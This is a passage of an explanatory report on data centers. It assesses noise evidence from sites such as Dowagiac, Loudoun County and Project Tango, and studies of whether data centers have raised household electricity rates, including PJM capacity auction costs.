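The conditions in Palm Beach County's *Zoning Application Staff Report* (2026) were stricter. Data center buildings would have to stand at least 850 feet inside the eastern property line, which would put them about 1,750 feet from Arden's homes and the school. PBA would have to commission a noise and vibration study every year. The site's low-frequency noise would not be allowed to measurably raise the dBC level at any residential property line above its pre-construction level.

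The dBC condition was probably the strictest. The limit for fixed machinery was 60 dBA at any hour, so the site could have been 12.6 dB louder than Jacobs predicted and still complied. The same conditions also capped "all sources" at 50 dBA at night, which seems to contradict the 60 dBA limit. None of these terms took effect for the larger project, because the commissioners rejected it.

### Readings from operating sites

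Project Tango's figures are predictions. Noise readings near operating data centers are available from three places that have drawn complaints. The Dowagiac reading comes from a homeowner's meter in a viral video described by the entertainment site BroBible. Chan (2023) reported in *Virginia's 'Data Center Alley' residents say an eerie hum is keeping them* that the operator of a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, took its own measurements. In neighboring Prince William County, the consultancy Nelson Acoustical (2025) monitored noise for the county.

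| Place | Reading | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowagiac, Michigan | 58–63 dB, scale not stated | A homeowner's porch, distance not stated | City fined the owner, residents sued |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Below 55 dB, exact level not stated | Neighborhoods close to the campus | Operator found it could run its fans at lower power |
| Prince William County, Virginia | 53 and 58 dBC, as the data centers' possible share | Monitors in a residential area | Some readings apparently over the limits, partly because of traffic |

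None of these readings is conclusive. The Dowagiac figure could be in dBA or dBC, and the same number means quite different things on the two scales. The Loudoun figure comes from the company that residents were complaining about. Nelson Acoustical was the most independent of the three sources, but it had to infer how much of the noise came from data centers.

### Dowagiac began as a bitcoin mine

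The Dowagiac data center that WPTV used as an example is too small to be a good comparison for Project Tango. BroBible gives the capacity of the site, which Hyperscale Data owns, as 30 megawatts, a twentieth of Project Tango's. That is below the 50-megawatt threshold that both New York and Palm Beach County use for their pauses, so the site isn't hyperscale by that measure.

Residents told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that cryptocurrency mining began around 2021 in an old industrial building across the street from their homes, and that the noise became constant in 2024 (*Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7*). That year the company announced that it would move its bitcoin mining to Montana and expand the Michigan site for AI, according to News From The States' *Federal class action lawsuit filed over Dowagiac data center noise*. The site was therefore a bitcoin mine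 at first, but it's less clear how much mining equipment remained when residents complained, or which machines they were hearing.

Bitcoin mines and AI data centers both run day and night, but they can sound different. A typical air-cooled mine holds thousands of small computers in sheds or containers that are open to the outside, and each computer has its own small, fast fans, which tend to whine. AI servers usually sit in a closed building, often with liquid cooling, and most of the noise outdoors comes from chillers and from larger, slower fans, which tend to hum. Tom's Hardware's *'It sounds like someone set up a vacuum'* describes the Dowagiac noise as a high-pitched whine, which fits mining equipment better but doesn't prove that mining was the cause.

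The same caution applies to the bitcoin mine near Granbury, Texas, another common example in arguments about data center noise. Its neighbors' experience is good evidence that thousands of fans running nonstop can make life miserable for people nearby, but much weaker evidence of how loud an enclosed, liquid-cooled AI center would be at the same distance.

In March 2026 Dowagiac adopted its first industrial noise ordinance, with limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. If the porch readings used the same decibel scale as the ordinance, the site met the daytime limit and exceeded the night limit by 3 to 8 dB. The city has fined the company, which disputes the readings and how the city took them. The company has offered to buy some residents' homes. The federal class action seeks compensation only for property damage, on behalf of people living within a mile of the site, according to Watershed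 Voice's *Dowagiac residents hear update on class-action lawsuit against Hyperscale Data Inc* (2026).

### Virginia's data centers

Loudoun County had 175 data centers in 2023, but the complaints Chan reported were about one campus, True North in Leesburg, which Compass Datacenters had just finished building. Residents filed more than 40 complaints with the county, comparing the sound to a helicopter, a freight train, a leaf blower and a drone that never left. Some lived several miles away. By the 6 dB rule, a source that measures 55 dB at 1,000 feet would produce about 40 dB at a mile and 31 dB at three miles. That's quiet, but a person in a rural area might hear it on a still night, especially if it's a steady tone.

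The noise varied with the outdoor temperature. True North blows in outdoor air when it's cool enough, which saves electricity but keeps the fans running. Residents said the site was fairly quiet above 70°F, loudest at about 50°F, and quieter again below 35°F. A consultant who measured the noise only on a summer afternoon would have missed the problem.

Compass said that its readings were below the county's 55-decibel limit and that it had found it could cool the servers with 20% less fan power. That reduction would probably make little difference to the noise. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so cutting power by 20% slows it by only about 7%. By the usual engineering rules, that makes it less than 2 dB quieter, a change most people would barely notice. One resident, Jeff Mach, did find the noise less annoying that fall but could still sometimes hear it indoors.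 Another, Ted Lewis, expected it to get worse again as the weather cooled.

Data center noise can be hard to separate from other noise, as Nelson Acoustical found when it monitored sound in Prince William County in the spring of 2025. The consultants compared readings from different locations and concluded that the dBC noise came partly from data centers. But readings also went far over the limits during the Monday morning rush hour, when matching levels at both locations pointed to traffic. They also recorded a strong 90-hertz tone that began around 2:45 a.m. on weekdays and sometimes reached the 60s or 70s in decibels. Data center cooling doesn't normally follow a weekday schedule, so another machine may have been responsible.

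### Complaints with no published readings

In Vineland, two residents who live about half a mile from the site told WHYY that noise was keeping people in their homes awake or would disturb their sleep. *The annoying buzz of our AI future is keeping Vineland awake*, an opinion column in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a hum that started and stopped without warning and often lasted for hours at night. The developer, DataOne, blamed construction and said the site wasn't breaking any noise rules. Construction may well explain some of the noise, but three data rooms were already running by April. New Jersey's limit after 10 p.m. is 50 decibels, so a few nights of readings at the nearest homes could show whether the site complies.

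Even the number of engines is uncertain. WHYY reported 32 gas engines, five of them for backup, plus six diesel generators. In December, families near the site filed a proposed class action that describes 62 gas generators, according to EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026). If the engines are equally loud, running 62 instead of 32 would add about 3 dB. According to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026), the suit names Microsoft, which is buying computing capacity at the site, while two earlier suits named only the campus owner.

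Microsoft also faces complaints about its own Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which opened in June 2026. *Microsoft AI data center faces Wisconsin lawsuit over noise and light pollution* (Lee, 2026) reports a class action filed on July 1 over noise, light, dust and heavy truck traffic. Some of that presumably comes from construction. But *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports that residents also describe a low hum that is hard to measure. Fairwater is a better test than Dowagiac of what large AI centers sound like, so independent dBC readings there would be especially useful.

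Freedman counted at least six lawsuits in 2026 alleging harmful noise and other effects from data centers. A lawsuit shows that people are upset enough to sue, but it doesn't establish how loud a site is, and none of the cases covered here has yet produced a court finding on noise. *Data Centers in the Crosshairs*, by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that defends companies against such claims, reports that the plaintiffs in a New Jersey case dropped it in June but could file again. The firm advises data center operators to measure the noise at their property lines before a plaintiff's expert does.

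### Where does "96 decibels" come from?

The claim that data centers produce "96 decibels, 24 hours a day" has gone viral, according to *Will these facilities be noisy?*, a page that the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, wrote for residents while drafting its own rules. The figure's origin is unclear, and without a location and a distance it is of very little use for judging what neighbors hear.

A level of 96 dB is plausible indoors, next to racks full of small fans running at high speed, but not as a typical level at someone's house. Sound at 96 dB has about 2,000 times the energy of the loudest sound measured on the Dowagiac porch. By Jacobs' figures, the level three feet from one of Project Tango's cooling modules would be about 70 dBA.

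Equipment ratings may add to the confusion. Jacobs lists each chiller at 103 dBA, but that is the machine's total sound output, and the level hundreds of feet away would be far lower. Duquesne University School of Law's *When the Hum Never Stops* notes that no single average fits every design and location, so there is no correct figure to replace 96.

### Can the noise make people ill?

Public health experts told Chan that long-term exposure to noise above about 70 decibels is associated with hearing loss and a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Data centers generally aren't that loud at neighbors' homes. The more realistic risks are poor sleep and annoyance, which start at much lower noise levels.

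The World Health Organization's 2009 guidelines for Europe recommend an average of no more than 40 dBA outdoors at night, with an interim target of 55 for places that can't yet reach it. If the Dowagiac readings were in dBA and the noise continued all night, the noise on the porch exceeded both figures. Jacobs' prediction for Project Tango falls between them. A site at Loudoun County's limit would comply with local law and just meet the interim target, but it would still be louder than the WHO recommends.

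The guidelines are based mostly on research into traffic and aircraft, which make noise in bursts. A data center's noise is continuous, without the sudden peaks that can wake people. Les Blomberg, who runs the nonprofit Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, compared it with lawn mowing, which neighbors tolerate partly because everyone does it and it ends. It's hard to know whether steady noise is better or worse for sleep than traffic noise at the same average level. Comparing people who live near data centers with similar people elsewhere would help answer that.

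The evidence for low-frequency noise is very different from the evidence for infrasound, though people often treat them as the same problem. Low-frequency noise, such as the 90-hertz tone in Prince William County, is audible. Infrasound is below about 20 hertz, too low for most people to hear unless it's extremely strong. Readings in dBA understate low-frequency noise. That is a good reason to measure in dBC as well, but it isn't evidence that a site emits harmful infrasound.

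The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026) reported that some residents blame a constant low-frequency vibration for ruining their health and homes. The BL:UF's *The Noise Coming Off Data Centers Might Be Making Neighbors Sick* lists headaches, nausea, insomnia and high blood pressure among the symptoms people report, but says it's an open question whether the sound causes them. Even Quiet Communities' *Is data center noise a health hazard?* (2026), from a group that campaigns against noise, says only that the noise "can be" a hazard. The symptoms may be real whatever their cause. Someone who sleeps badly because of an audible hum, for example, could easily have headaches without infrasound being involved.

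Jacobs' study can't settle the matter for Project Tango because its equipment ratings don't cover infrasound. Testing the claim would require microphones that can measure infrasound, placed inside and outside people's homes, and ideally a comparison of symptoms with the data center's equipment on and off.

### What has made data centers quieter?

Builders can reduce the noise by choosing larger, slower fans, putting walls around transformers, or lining exhaust openings with sound-absorbing baffles, which Salas O'Brien calls the most common treatment for chillers. Distance also helps, but it takes a lot of land. Moving equipment from 500 to 1,000 feet away lowers the noise by about 6 dB, and lowering it by another 6 dB means moving the equipment to 2,000 feet. In Vineland, DataOne is building earth berms and fitting mufflers. It has also bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet for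 employees to live in, which leaves fewer outsiders to complain but doesn't reduce the noise.

Very little before-and-after evidence exists on how well these measures work. The closest example is True North, where the company reported a saving in fan power rather than a change in decibels. Residents' views of the result varied, and they couldn't easily tell how much the company's adjustments had helped because the weather was changing at the same time.

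Local noise limits vary widely. Linn Valley's draft would allow 45 dBA at the nearest home at night, while Palm Beach County allows 60 dBA from fixed machinery, about 30 times as much sound energy. Linn Valley's draft would also require data centers to be at least 500 feet from any home, or 1,000 feet for large facilities, and would ban generators as a main source of power.

A fixed limit can be too loose for a quiet rural area and pointless beside a highway. Chandler, Arizona, ties its limit to existing noise instead. Klareich (2024), in notes for officials in Frederick County, Maryland, describes Chandler's ordinance, which took effect in January 2023. Developers must measure the noise before they build, keep the finished site from exceeding that baseline, and repeat the study at peak operation every year for five years. The ordinance also restricts when operators can test generators and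 requires them to give notice. Palm Beach County's dBC condition for Project Tango used the same approach for low-frequency noise, which a dBA limit would mostly miss.

Rules like these work only if the baseline is right. Jacobs' readings near Arden differed by about 15 dB between two nights in the same week. If the developer had measured only on the louder night, the data center could have been much louder than the neighborhood is on a quiet night without exceeding the baseline.

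### How common are noise problems?

Most data centers probably don't cause serious noise problems. Roughly 3,000 operate nationwide, and Freedman found at least six lawsuits this year. Loudoun County had 175 data centers, but the complaints Chan described there were about a single new campus. There is no national count of complaints, so any figure for the share of trouble-free sites would be a guess. A lack of complaints also doesn't prove that a data center is quiet, because many are in industrial parks with no homes nearby, and some people put up with noise without reporting it.

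The evidence also comes more from older and smaller sites than from the ones now in dispute. A 600-megawatt campus has 20 times the capacity of the Dowagiac site. With the same equipment at the same distance, it would be about 13 dB louder. Better equipment and more land could cancel that out, as Jacobs predicted they would at Project Tango, or the site could turn out louder than planned. A county can find out by choosing a consultant and requiring the operator to pay for readings at the nearest homes, in both dBA and dBC, on cool nights as well as hot days.

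## Have data centers raised household electricity rates so far?

Through 2024, data centers probably didn't raise household electricity rates much in most of the United States, and they may have lowered them slightly. Some places are likely exceptions. One study found increases of a few percent in counties with small utilities, and data centers have since helped push up costs in PJM, the grid region that covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. A popular claim that bills near data centers have risen by as much as 267% is false. But hardly any of this evidence covers the very large AI sites that most of the moratoriums are about.

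### What households pay for

An electricity bill is the rate, or price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), times the amount used, plus any fixed monthly charges. Part of the rate pays for generation (power plants and their fuel), part for transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances), and part for distribution (the local poles, wires and transformers). The rest covers things like taxes, storm repairs and energy efficiency programs. The Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham estimates that supply, which is mostly generation, makes up about 30% to 50% of a household's bill (cited in McCullough 2026, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, a PolitiFact fact-check).

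States use two main systems to set household electricity rates. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in some states a single utility owns the power plants and the lines, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs plus a profit on what it has built. In others, the utility owns the local lines but buys its power on a wholesale market. Under both systems, new costs can take months or years to reach customers, because regulators have to approve new rates and many utilities buy power well in advance.

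Beer and the other authors work for E3, an energy consultancy. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their report and reviewed it before publication.

### How a new customer can move the rate either way

Many of a utility's costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kWh) a year. It has to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. Then several data centers arrive and use another 2 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 230 megawatts.

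If the utility has plenty of spare capacity, serving the data centers might add only $100 million a year in fixed costs. Spreading the new total of $1,100 million over 12 terawatt-hours lowers the charge to about 9.2 cents per kWh. If the utility needs new power plants and lines, the data centers might add $300 million instead, raising the charge to about 10.8 cents. A home using 10,500 kWh a year would save about $88 in the first case and pay about $88 more in the second.

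The break-even point is $200 million, because the new sales then cost 10 cents per kWh, the same as the old ones. The average cost per kWh falls if the new sales cost less than that and rises if they cost more.

This assumes that data centers pay the same charge as everyone else, but large customers rarely do. If the data centers negotiated a charge of 4 cents, they would contribute $80 million. Even in the cheap case, the other customers would have to cover the remaining $1,020 million. Their charge would rise to 10.2 cents, even though the average for all customers fell. A study of average rates could therefore find a benefit that households did not receive.

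New demand from data centers can also raise what utilities spend on fuel and wholesale power. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for all of them. If new demand forces the grid operator to turn on a more expensive plant, utilities pay more for the power their existing customers were already using, except where they have a long-term contract at a fixed price. Because these markets often cover several states, a data center in one state can raise costs for households in another.

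### Five attempts to measure the effect

Researchers have looked for the net effect on electricity prices at several scales. Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) compared states in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed article from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) also compared states in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), but they tried to separate the effect of data centers from that of other growth in electricity demand.

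Yue and Zeng compared counties in a working paper, which they summarized in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), also compared counties. Kiran Garimella and collaborators at Rutgers University used ZIP codes and utility territories, as described in New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026).

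| Study | What it compared | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 48 states, by growth in total electricity sales | 2019–2024 | 10% more sales went with an average rate 0.6 cents per kWh lower, but with no clear change for homes |
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, by data center capacity | 2015–2024 | Residential rates 3.5% lower for each doubling of capacity |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center | 2010–2024 | Rates about 5% higher where the utility's territory was small |
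| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, by growth in data center revenue | 1995–2020 | Higher rates, but no clear effect within states |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | ZIP codes and utility territories in 24 states | 2014–2024 | No clear effect on household bills |

### States that sold more electricity

The average US electricity price rose 23% from 2019 to 2024, roughly in line with inflation. Wiser and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17. California had by far the largest increase, 6.2 cents per kWh, mostly because of wildfires. Prices tended to fall in states where electricity sales were growing and rise in states where sales were shrinking. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements, natural gas prices and several other factors.

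The likely explanation is that, as in the cheap case in the example above, growing sales spread the utilities' costs over more kilowatt-hours. Utilities were spending heavily to replace old poles and wires, which they would have had to do anyway.

But this result covers all electricity sales, including those to factories and electric cars as well as data centers. For residential rates alone, the effect was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Commercial customers accounted for most of the growth, and Wiser and colleagues note that utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favor large customers. Households may therefore have received little of the benefit.

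Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company that uses a lot of electricity has a strong incentive to build where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so demand would grow more in places with low prices even if that growth did nothing to lower them.

LBNL and analysts from the Brattle Group, a consultancy, have since updated LBNL's figures. The July version of LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) has data through 2025. Beer and colleagues report that the newer LBNL work found much the same pattern as before, except in the PJM region.

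### What a 1947 highway plan has to do with it

Watten and colleagues tried to account for data centers choosing states with cheap electricity. They used what economists call an instrument, which is something that makes some states more attractive to data centers but is otherwise unrelated to electricity prices. Their instrument was the number of miles of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947.

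Data centers need fast fiber-optic connections, and companies have laid much of the country's long-distance fiber along interstate highways. States with more planned highway therefore tended to attract more data centers decades later. Planners chose the routes in 1947, so electricity rates in 2024 could not have influenced them. If states with more planned highway have lower rates today, and the highways affect rates only through data centers, then data centers are probably the reason. The researchers adjusted for population, economic output, region and household electricity use.

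They estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. Even if the model is right, 3.5% is somewhat too high, because the model uses logarithms, where a doubling counts as 0.69 rather than 1. The estimated reduction from an actual doubling is 1 − 2^(−0.035), or about 2.4%.

A bigger problem with EPRI's headline number is that it combines figures from different periods. In a brief for general readers, Watten and colleagues wrote that data center growth lowered average residential rates by roughly 6% between 2019 and 2024. They calculated this by multiplying the growth from those years by the estimate for the whole period since 2015. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, and using it would give a fall of about 3%.

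### Does the highway method work?

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that planned highway miles predict where data centers were built, which they do, but not very strongly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 7.9 in the main analysis, and economists generally want at least 10. A test designed for weak instruments still ruled out an increase, and the instrument was stronger for 2019 to 2024, with an F-statistic of 21.6.

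The second assumption, that highway miles affect electricity rates only through data centers, is harder to accept. Among states with similar populations, those with more planned highway are presumably more spread out. They may have more room for cheap wind farms, which would lower rates, or need more power line per customer, which would raise them. More highway may also have brought warehouses and factories, which spread a utility's fixed costs over more electricity sales, as data centers do.

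The plan also never changes, so the researchers couldn't use it to compare a state with its own past. Instead, they compared states with their neighbors within 16 regions. A state that already had cheap electricity in 1990 could therefore look like one where data centers had made it cheap. Four of the regions consist of a single state (California, Florida, New York and Texas), so the highway comparison provides very little evidence about data centers in some of the country's largest electricity markets.

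Watten and colleagues found no effect when they looked at changes from one year to the next. They suggest that the savings take time to appear, which is plausible because rates change slowly. But the year-to-year comparison would also show no effect if the differences between states existed before the data centers did. Checking whether states with more planned highway already had lower rates before the data centers arrived would help distinguish these explanations.

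The EPRI brief also reports no evidence that data centers affected rates in neighboring states, but its test was far too weak to detect an effect. The F-statistic was 0.7, and the confidence interval had no upper or lower limit, so the result is compatible with any effect.

EPRI, a nonprofit research organization, has a stake in the subject because it gets much of its money from utilities, which profit from building plants and lines for new customers. That's a reason to check the work carefully, but the researchers published the results that didn't help their case along with the ones that did. Their paper is fairly good evidence that data centers didn't cause large rate increases in the average state through 2024, but much weaker evidence that they caused rates to fall.

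Simpler comparisons also don't show a large increase. Data centers use more than a fifth of Virginia's electricity, a larger share than in any other state, but residential rates there rose about as much as the national average between 2015 and 2024.

### Why one county study found increases

Yue and Zeng, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Most utilities serve several counties, which makes a local effect hard to see. Where the utility's territory was small enough to detect one, rates rose by about 5%. Their working paper reports a rise of 6.6% for industrial customers and 3.6% for both household and commercial customers.

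Utility size and timing may explain why this result differs from the state averages. A large utility can spread the cost of a new substation over a million customers, while a small one may have only a few thousand. The researchers compared the three years before a data center opened with the three years after, when the utility may already be charging for new equipment but the data center isn't yet using much power. In that case, some of the increase could later disappear.

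Local growth may also explain part of the increase, since counties that attract data centers are often growing anyway, and growth requires spending on the grid. The size of the effect makes this more likely. The typical first data center in the study was only 10 megawatts and used about 1.2% of its utility's annual electricity. To raise the average rate by 5%, it would have to raise the utility's total costs by more than 6%, so each kilowatt-hour it used would cost the utility about five times as much to supply as the average one. The data center's share of electricity use would be larger at the small utilities where the increases occurred, which makes the result more believable but doesn't remove the doubt.

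The study found no clear effect in counties with larger utilities, but there may still have been one, since a cost shared among dozens of counties would barely show up in a comparison between them. Yue and Zeng say the effect on electricity was harder to determine than the effects on jobs and wages.

### The other county study

Alvarez and colleagues also found higher electricity prices where data centers grew. Like the EPRI team, they used the location of fiber to separate the effect of data centers from the reasons companies chose a site. They also used each county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980. Although both studies relied on the location of fiber, they got opposite results. At least one must be measuring something besides the effect of data centers, unless the effects within a county differ from those across a state.

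The size of the county result is hard to believe. The paper describes its price changes as percentages, but they seem to be in dollars. It lists an average change of 0.038 from 1995 to 2020, which fits the actual national increase of nearly 4 cents per kWh but not the percentage increase of over 50%. If so, having a data center added 3.9 cents per kWh, about as much as the average county's entire increase over those 25 years.

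When the researchers compared only counties in the same state, the estimate fell by almost 90% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original effect therefore came from differences between states. California, for example, has many data centers and many college-educated city dwellers, and its rates have risen sharply because of wildfires. But a comparison within states would miss any increase that data centers caused equally across a whole state.

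Alvarez and colleagues have since revised the paper to use a new instrument, based on where the terrain made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build and where data centers could connect to them. They still find higher electricity prices, but only some time after the data centers arrive.

### What happened to household bills

The Rutgers study is the most direct test of what households paid. Garimella's team linked 2,277 data centers to the electricity costs households reported to the Census Bureau. At first, monthly bills seemed to be $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average bill of about $164. When the researchers compared only places with similar bills beforehand, the difference shrank to about 90 cents, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

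ZIP codes are the wrong scale for this question because a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory, so the researchers also compared whole territories. They found an increase of 35 cents a month when they weighted all utilities equally and a decrease of $2 when they gave more weight to utilities with more households. Neither figure was statistically significant.

In some of the ZIP code results, however, bills rose four to five years after a data center opened, about when the cost of new power lines might reach customers. The pattern didn't clearly appear across whole utility territories, and relatively few data centers had been open long enough to check. The study also measured bills rather than rates, so a drop in household electricity use could hide a rate increase.

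### Where the 267% figure came from

The most alarming number in the debate comes from Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (September 2025). The article compared the locations of data centers with wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers, at tens of thousands of points on the grid called nodes. At some nodes near data centers, the wholesale price was 267% higher in April 2025 than in April 2020, which was the largest increase rather than a typical one.

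The starting month also makes the increase look larger. In April 2020, much of the country was in its first full month of pandemic lockdown, and electricity demand and natural gas prices were unusually low. Gas prices had roughly doubled by April 2025, which would have raised wholesale electricity prices in many places even if no new data centers had been built.

Bloomberg also found that more than 70% of the price increases were within 50 miles of a data center, according to *+267%*, Keegan's post for the news site Sherwood. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the nodes where prices didn't rise were probably within 50 miles of a data center too. More than a third of Americans live within five miles of one.

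Some coverage almost immediately made it less clear that the figure was for wholesale electricity. Bloomberg's own headline referred to "power bills," though the line below it gave the wholesale figure and said the cost was "being passed on to customers." Tom's Hardware kept the word "wholesale." Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025), published two days after Bloomberg's article, described an increase in "power costs," which a reader could easily take to mean household costs.

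McCullough found that CBS News in April 2026 and Fortune in May had both described the 267% increase in wholesale prices as an increase in what consumers pay. On June 5, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts posted that people living near a large data center had seen their bills rise by as much as 267% in five years. When PolitiFact asked for evidence, her office cited the CBS and Fortune reports. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False."

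Even in an extreme case, a bill would not rise by 267%. If a utility bought all its power at the worst node and passed on the full increase, and supply had made up 30% to 50% of the bill, the bill would rise by 80% to 134%. Most utilities buy power at many nodes and sign contracts in advance, so their costs rise much less than the price at any one node.

Between March 2021 and March 2026, the average residential electricity price rose 42% nationally, 94% in Washington, D.C., and 74% in Maryland, according to federal data that McCullough cites. D.C. and Maryland are in the PJM region, where data centers contributed to the increase. But residential prices also rose 73% in Maine, which has very few data centers.

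### Why data through 2024 can't settle the question

Average rates can fall while some people pay much more. Suppose rates rise by 10% at one utility and fall by 2% at nine others of the same size. The average falls by 0.8%, so someone comparing averages would conclude that data centers had saved people money, even though the first utility's customers were paying 10% more.

Comparisons between places also miss costs that all of them share. If data centers in Virginia raise the price of power across PJM, rates go up in New Jersey and Pennsylvania too, so Virginia doesn't stand out. The EPRI researchers say their method also leaves out any national effect on natural gas prices, though they expect it was small through 2024.

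Data centers have changed too. Project Tango would have been 60 times the size of the typical first data center in Yue and Zeng's study. The New Jersey State Policy Lab sums up its answer as "Mostly Not. Yet," and describes most of the sites in the Rutgers sample as traditional data centers from before the AI boom.

The grid has less spare capacity for data centers than it used to. Gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, transformers are scarce, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. Watten and colleagues argue that new supply should still cost less than the average customer pays. They take a wholesale price of about 4 cents per kWh, add less than 4 cents for a new gas plant, and compare the total with an average retail rate of about 12 cents. But the wholesale and retail prices are from 2014 to 2016, and the calculation assumes someone can build the plant in time. If nobody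 can, more buyers compete for the same power, and the price rises for everyone in the market.

For this reason, EPRI's brief warns that its findings may not apply to larger AI data centers. Latitude Media considers the missing years the study's biggest weakness. Residential rates roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation.

One year's increase doesn't show that data centers were responsible, but other researchers also think the earlier pattern may be ending. Rhodium Group, in *Caught in the Current* (2026), agrees that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but concludes that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM and added to the shortage of grid equipment. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on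 Global Energy Policy, describes growing demand as an increasingly important cause of recent price increases.

Proposed data centers can raise rates even if they are never built. In the earlier example, the utility spent an extra $300 million a year to serve 2 terawatt-hours of new demand, and the charge for fixed costs rose from 10 cents to 10.8. If the utility made the same investments but the data centers were never built, it would have to recover $1.3 billion a year from its original 10 terawatt-hours of sales. The charge would rise to 13 cents, and the average home would pay about $315 more a year.

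## Who pays for the new power plants and lines that data centers need?

Other customers usually pay part of the cost, and how much depends heavily on where they live. In PJM, data centers have helped raise a charge that almost every customer pays, including people hundreds of miles from the nearest data center. PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of that charge over four years to data centers, and more than half of that amount is not yet due. Florida has no such charge, but its customers could spend decades paying for power plants that a utility built for a data center.

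### How a forecast becomes a charge

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. It sets the payment in a capacity auction, and plants earn it on top of what they get for the electricity they generate. The auction in July 2026 covered the year from June 2028 to May 2029.

PJM first forecasts peak demand. It predicts most of this from past use, weather and the economy, but for data centers it relies mainly on local utilities to report the projects they expect. It then adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. For 2028/29, PJM wanted 20% more generating capacity than peak demand, so that supply would run short only about one day in ten years.

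Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It pays every plant it accepts the same price, whether it's a new gas plant or a nuclear plant from the 1970s.

A small shortage can raise that price a lot. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describe PJM's standard formula. The price is at its maximum when plants can provide 99% of the capacity PJM wants, half the maximum at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. PJM wanted about 156,000 megawatts in July, so a difference of 3,900 megawatts, roughly the demand of six or seven Project Tangos, could double the price. (A temporary cap and floor now limit how far it can move.)

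Finally, PJM bills the companies that supply homes and businesses, largely according to how much their customers use at peak times, and those companies pass the cost on. For a home that accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of capacity, the annual cost would be about $26 at the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt per day and about $297 at the July 2026 price of $325. The increase would apply even if the home were in a rural county with no data centers and used no more electricity than before.

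Data centers caused only part of that increase, and some customers will avoid much of it. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the July total at $16.4 billion but notes that customers won't necessarily pay that much. Some utilities own their plants or bought capacity under separate contracts, which shields them from the auction price. But New Jersey's customers are fully exposed to PJM's markets, according to Lahvis and colleagues.

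### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38%, to data centers (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Across the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%, to them.

| Year of service | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Amount attributed to data centers |
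|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not part of the estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | About $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The monitor got these figures by rerunning each auction with data center demand removed from the forecast and the power plants' offers unchanged. It attributes the difference between the actual total and the recalculated one to data centers.

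The amount fell over the four auctions even though forecast data center demand nearly tripled, from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. The price cap is the likely reason. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it, so the total no longer includes the cost of each additional data center. The monitor estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

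The method also assumes that the same plants would have made the same offers without data centers. If prices had stayed low, some older plants would probably have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. The estimate is therefore somewhat too high, though nobody knows by how much.

The $6.3 billion is also more than data centers would cost everyone else, because data centers pay capacity charges too. If all the data centers in the July forecast were running, they would make up about 13% of peak demand and pay roughly $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $4.2 billion more than without any data centers. If the new data centers don't arrive, other customers also have to cover those data centers' share.

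### Most of that demand doesn't exist yet

PJM counted only about 5,000 of the 21,470 megawatts in the July forecast as existing data center demand. The other 16,436 megawatts, more than three-quarters of the total, were growth that utilities expected.

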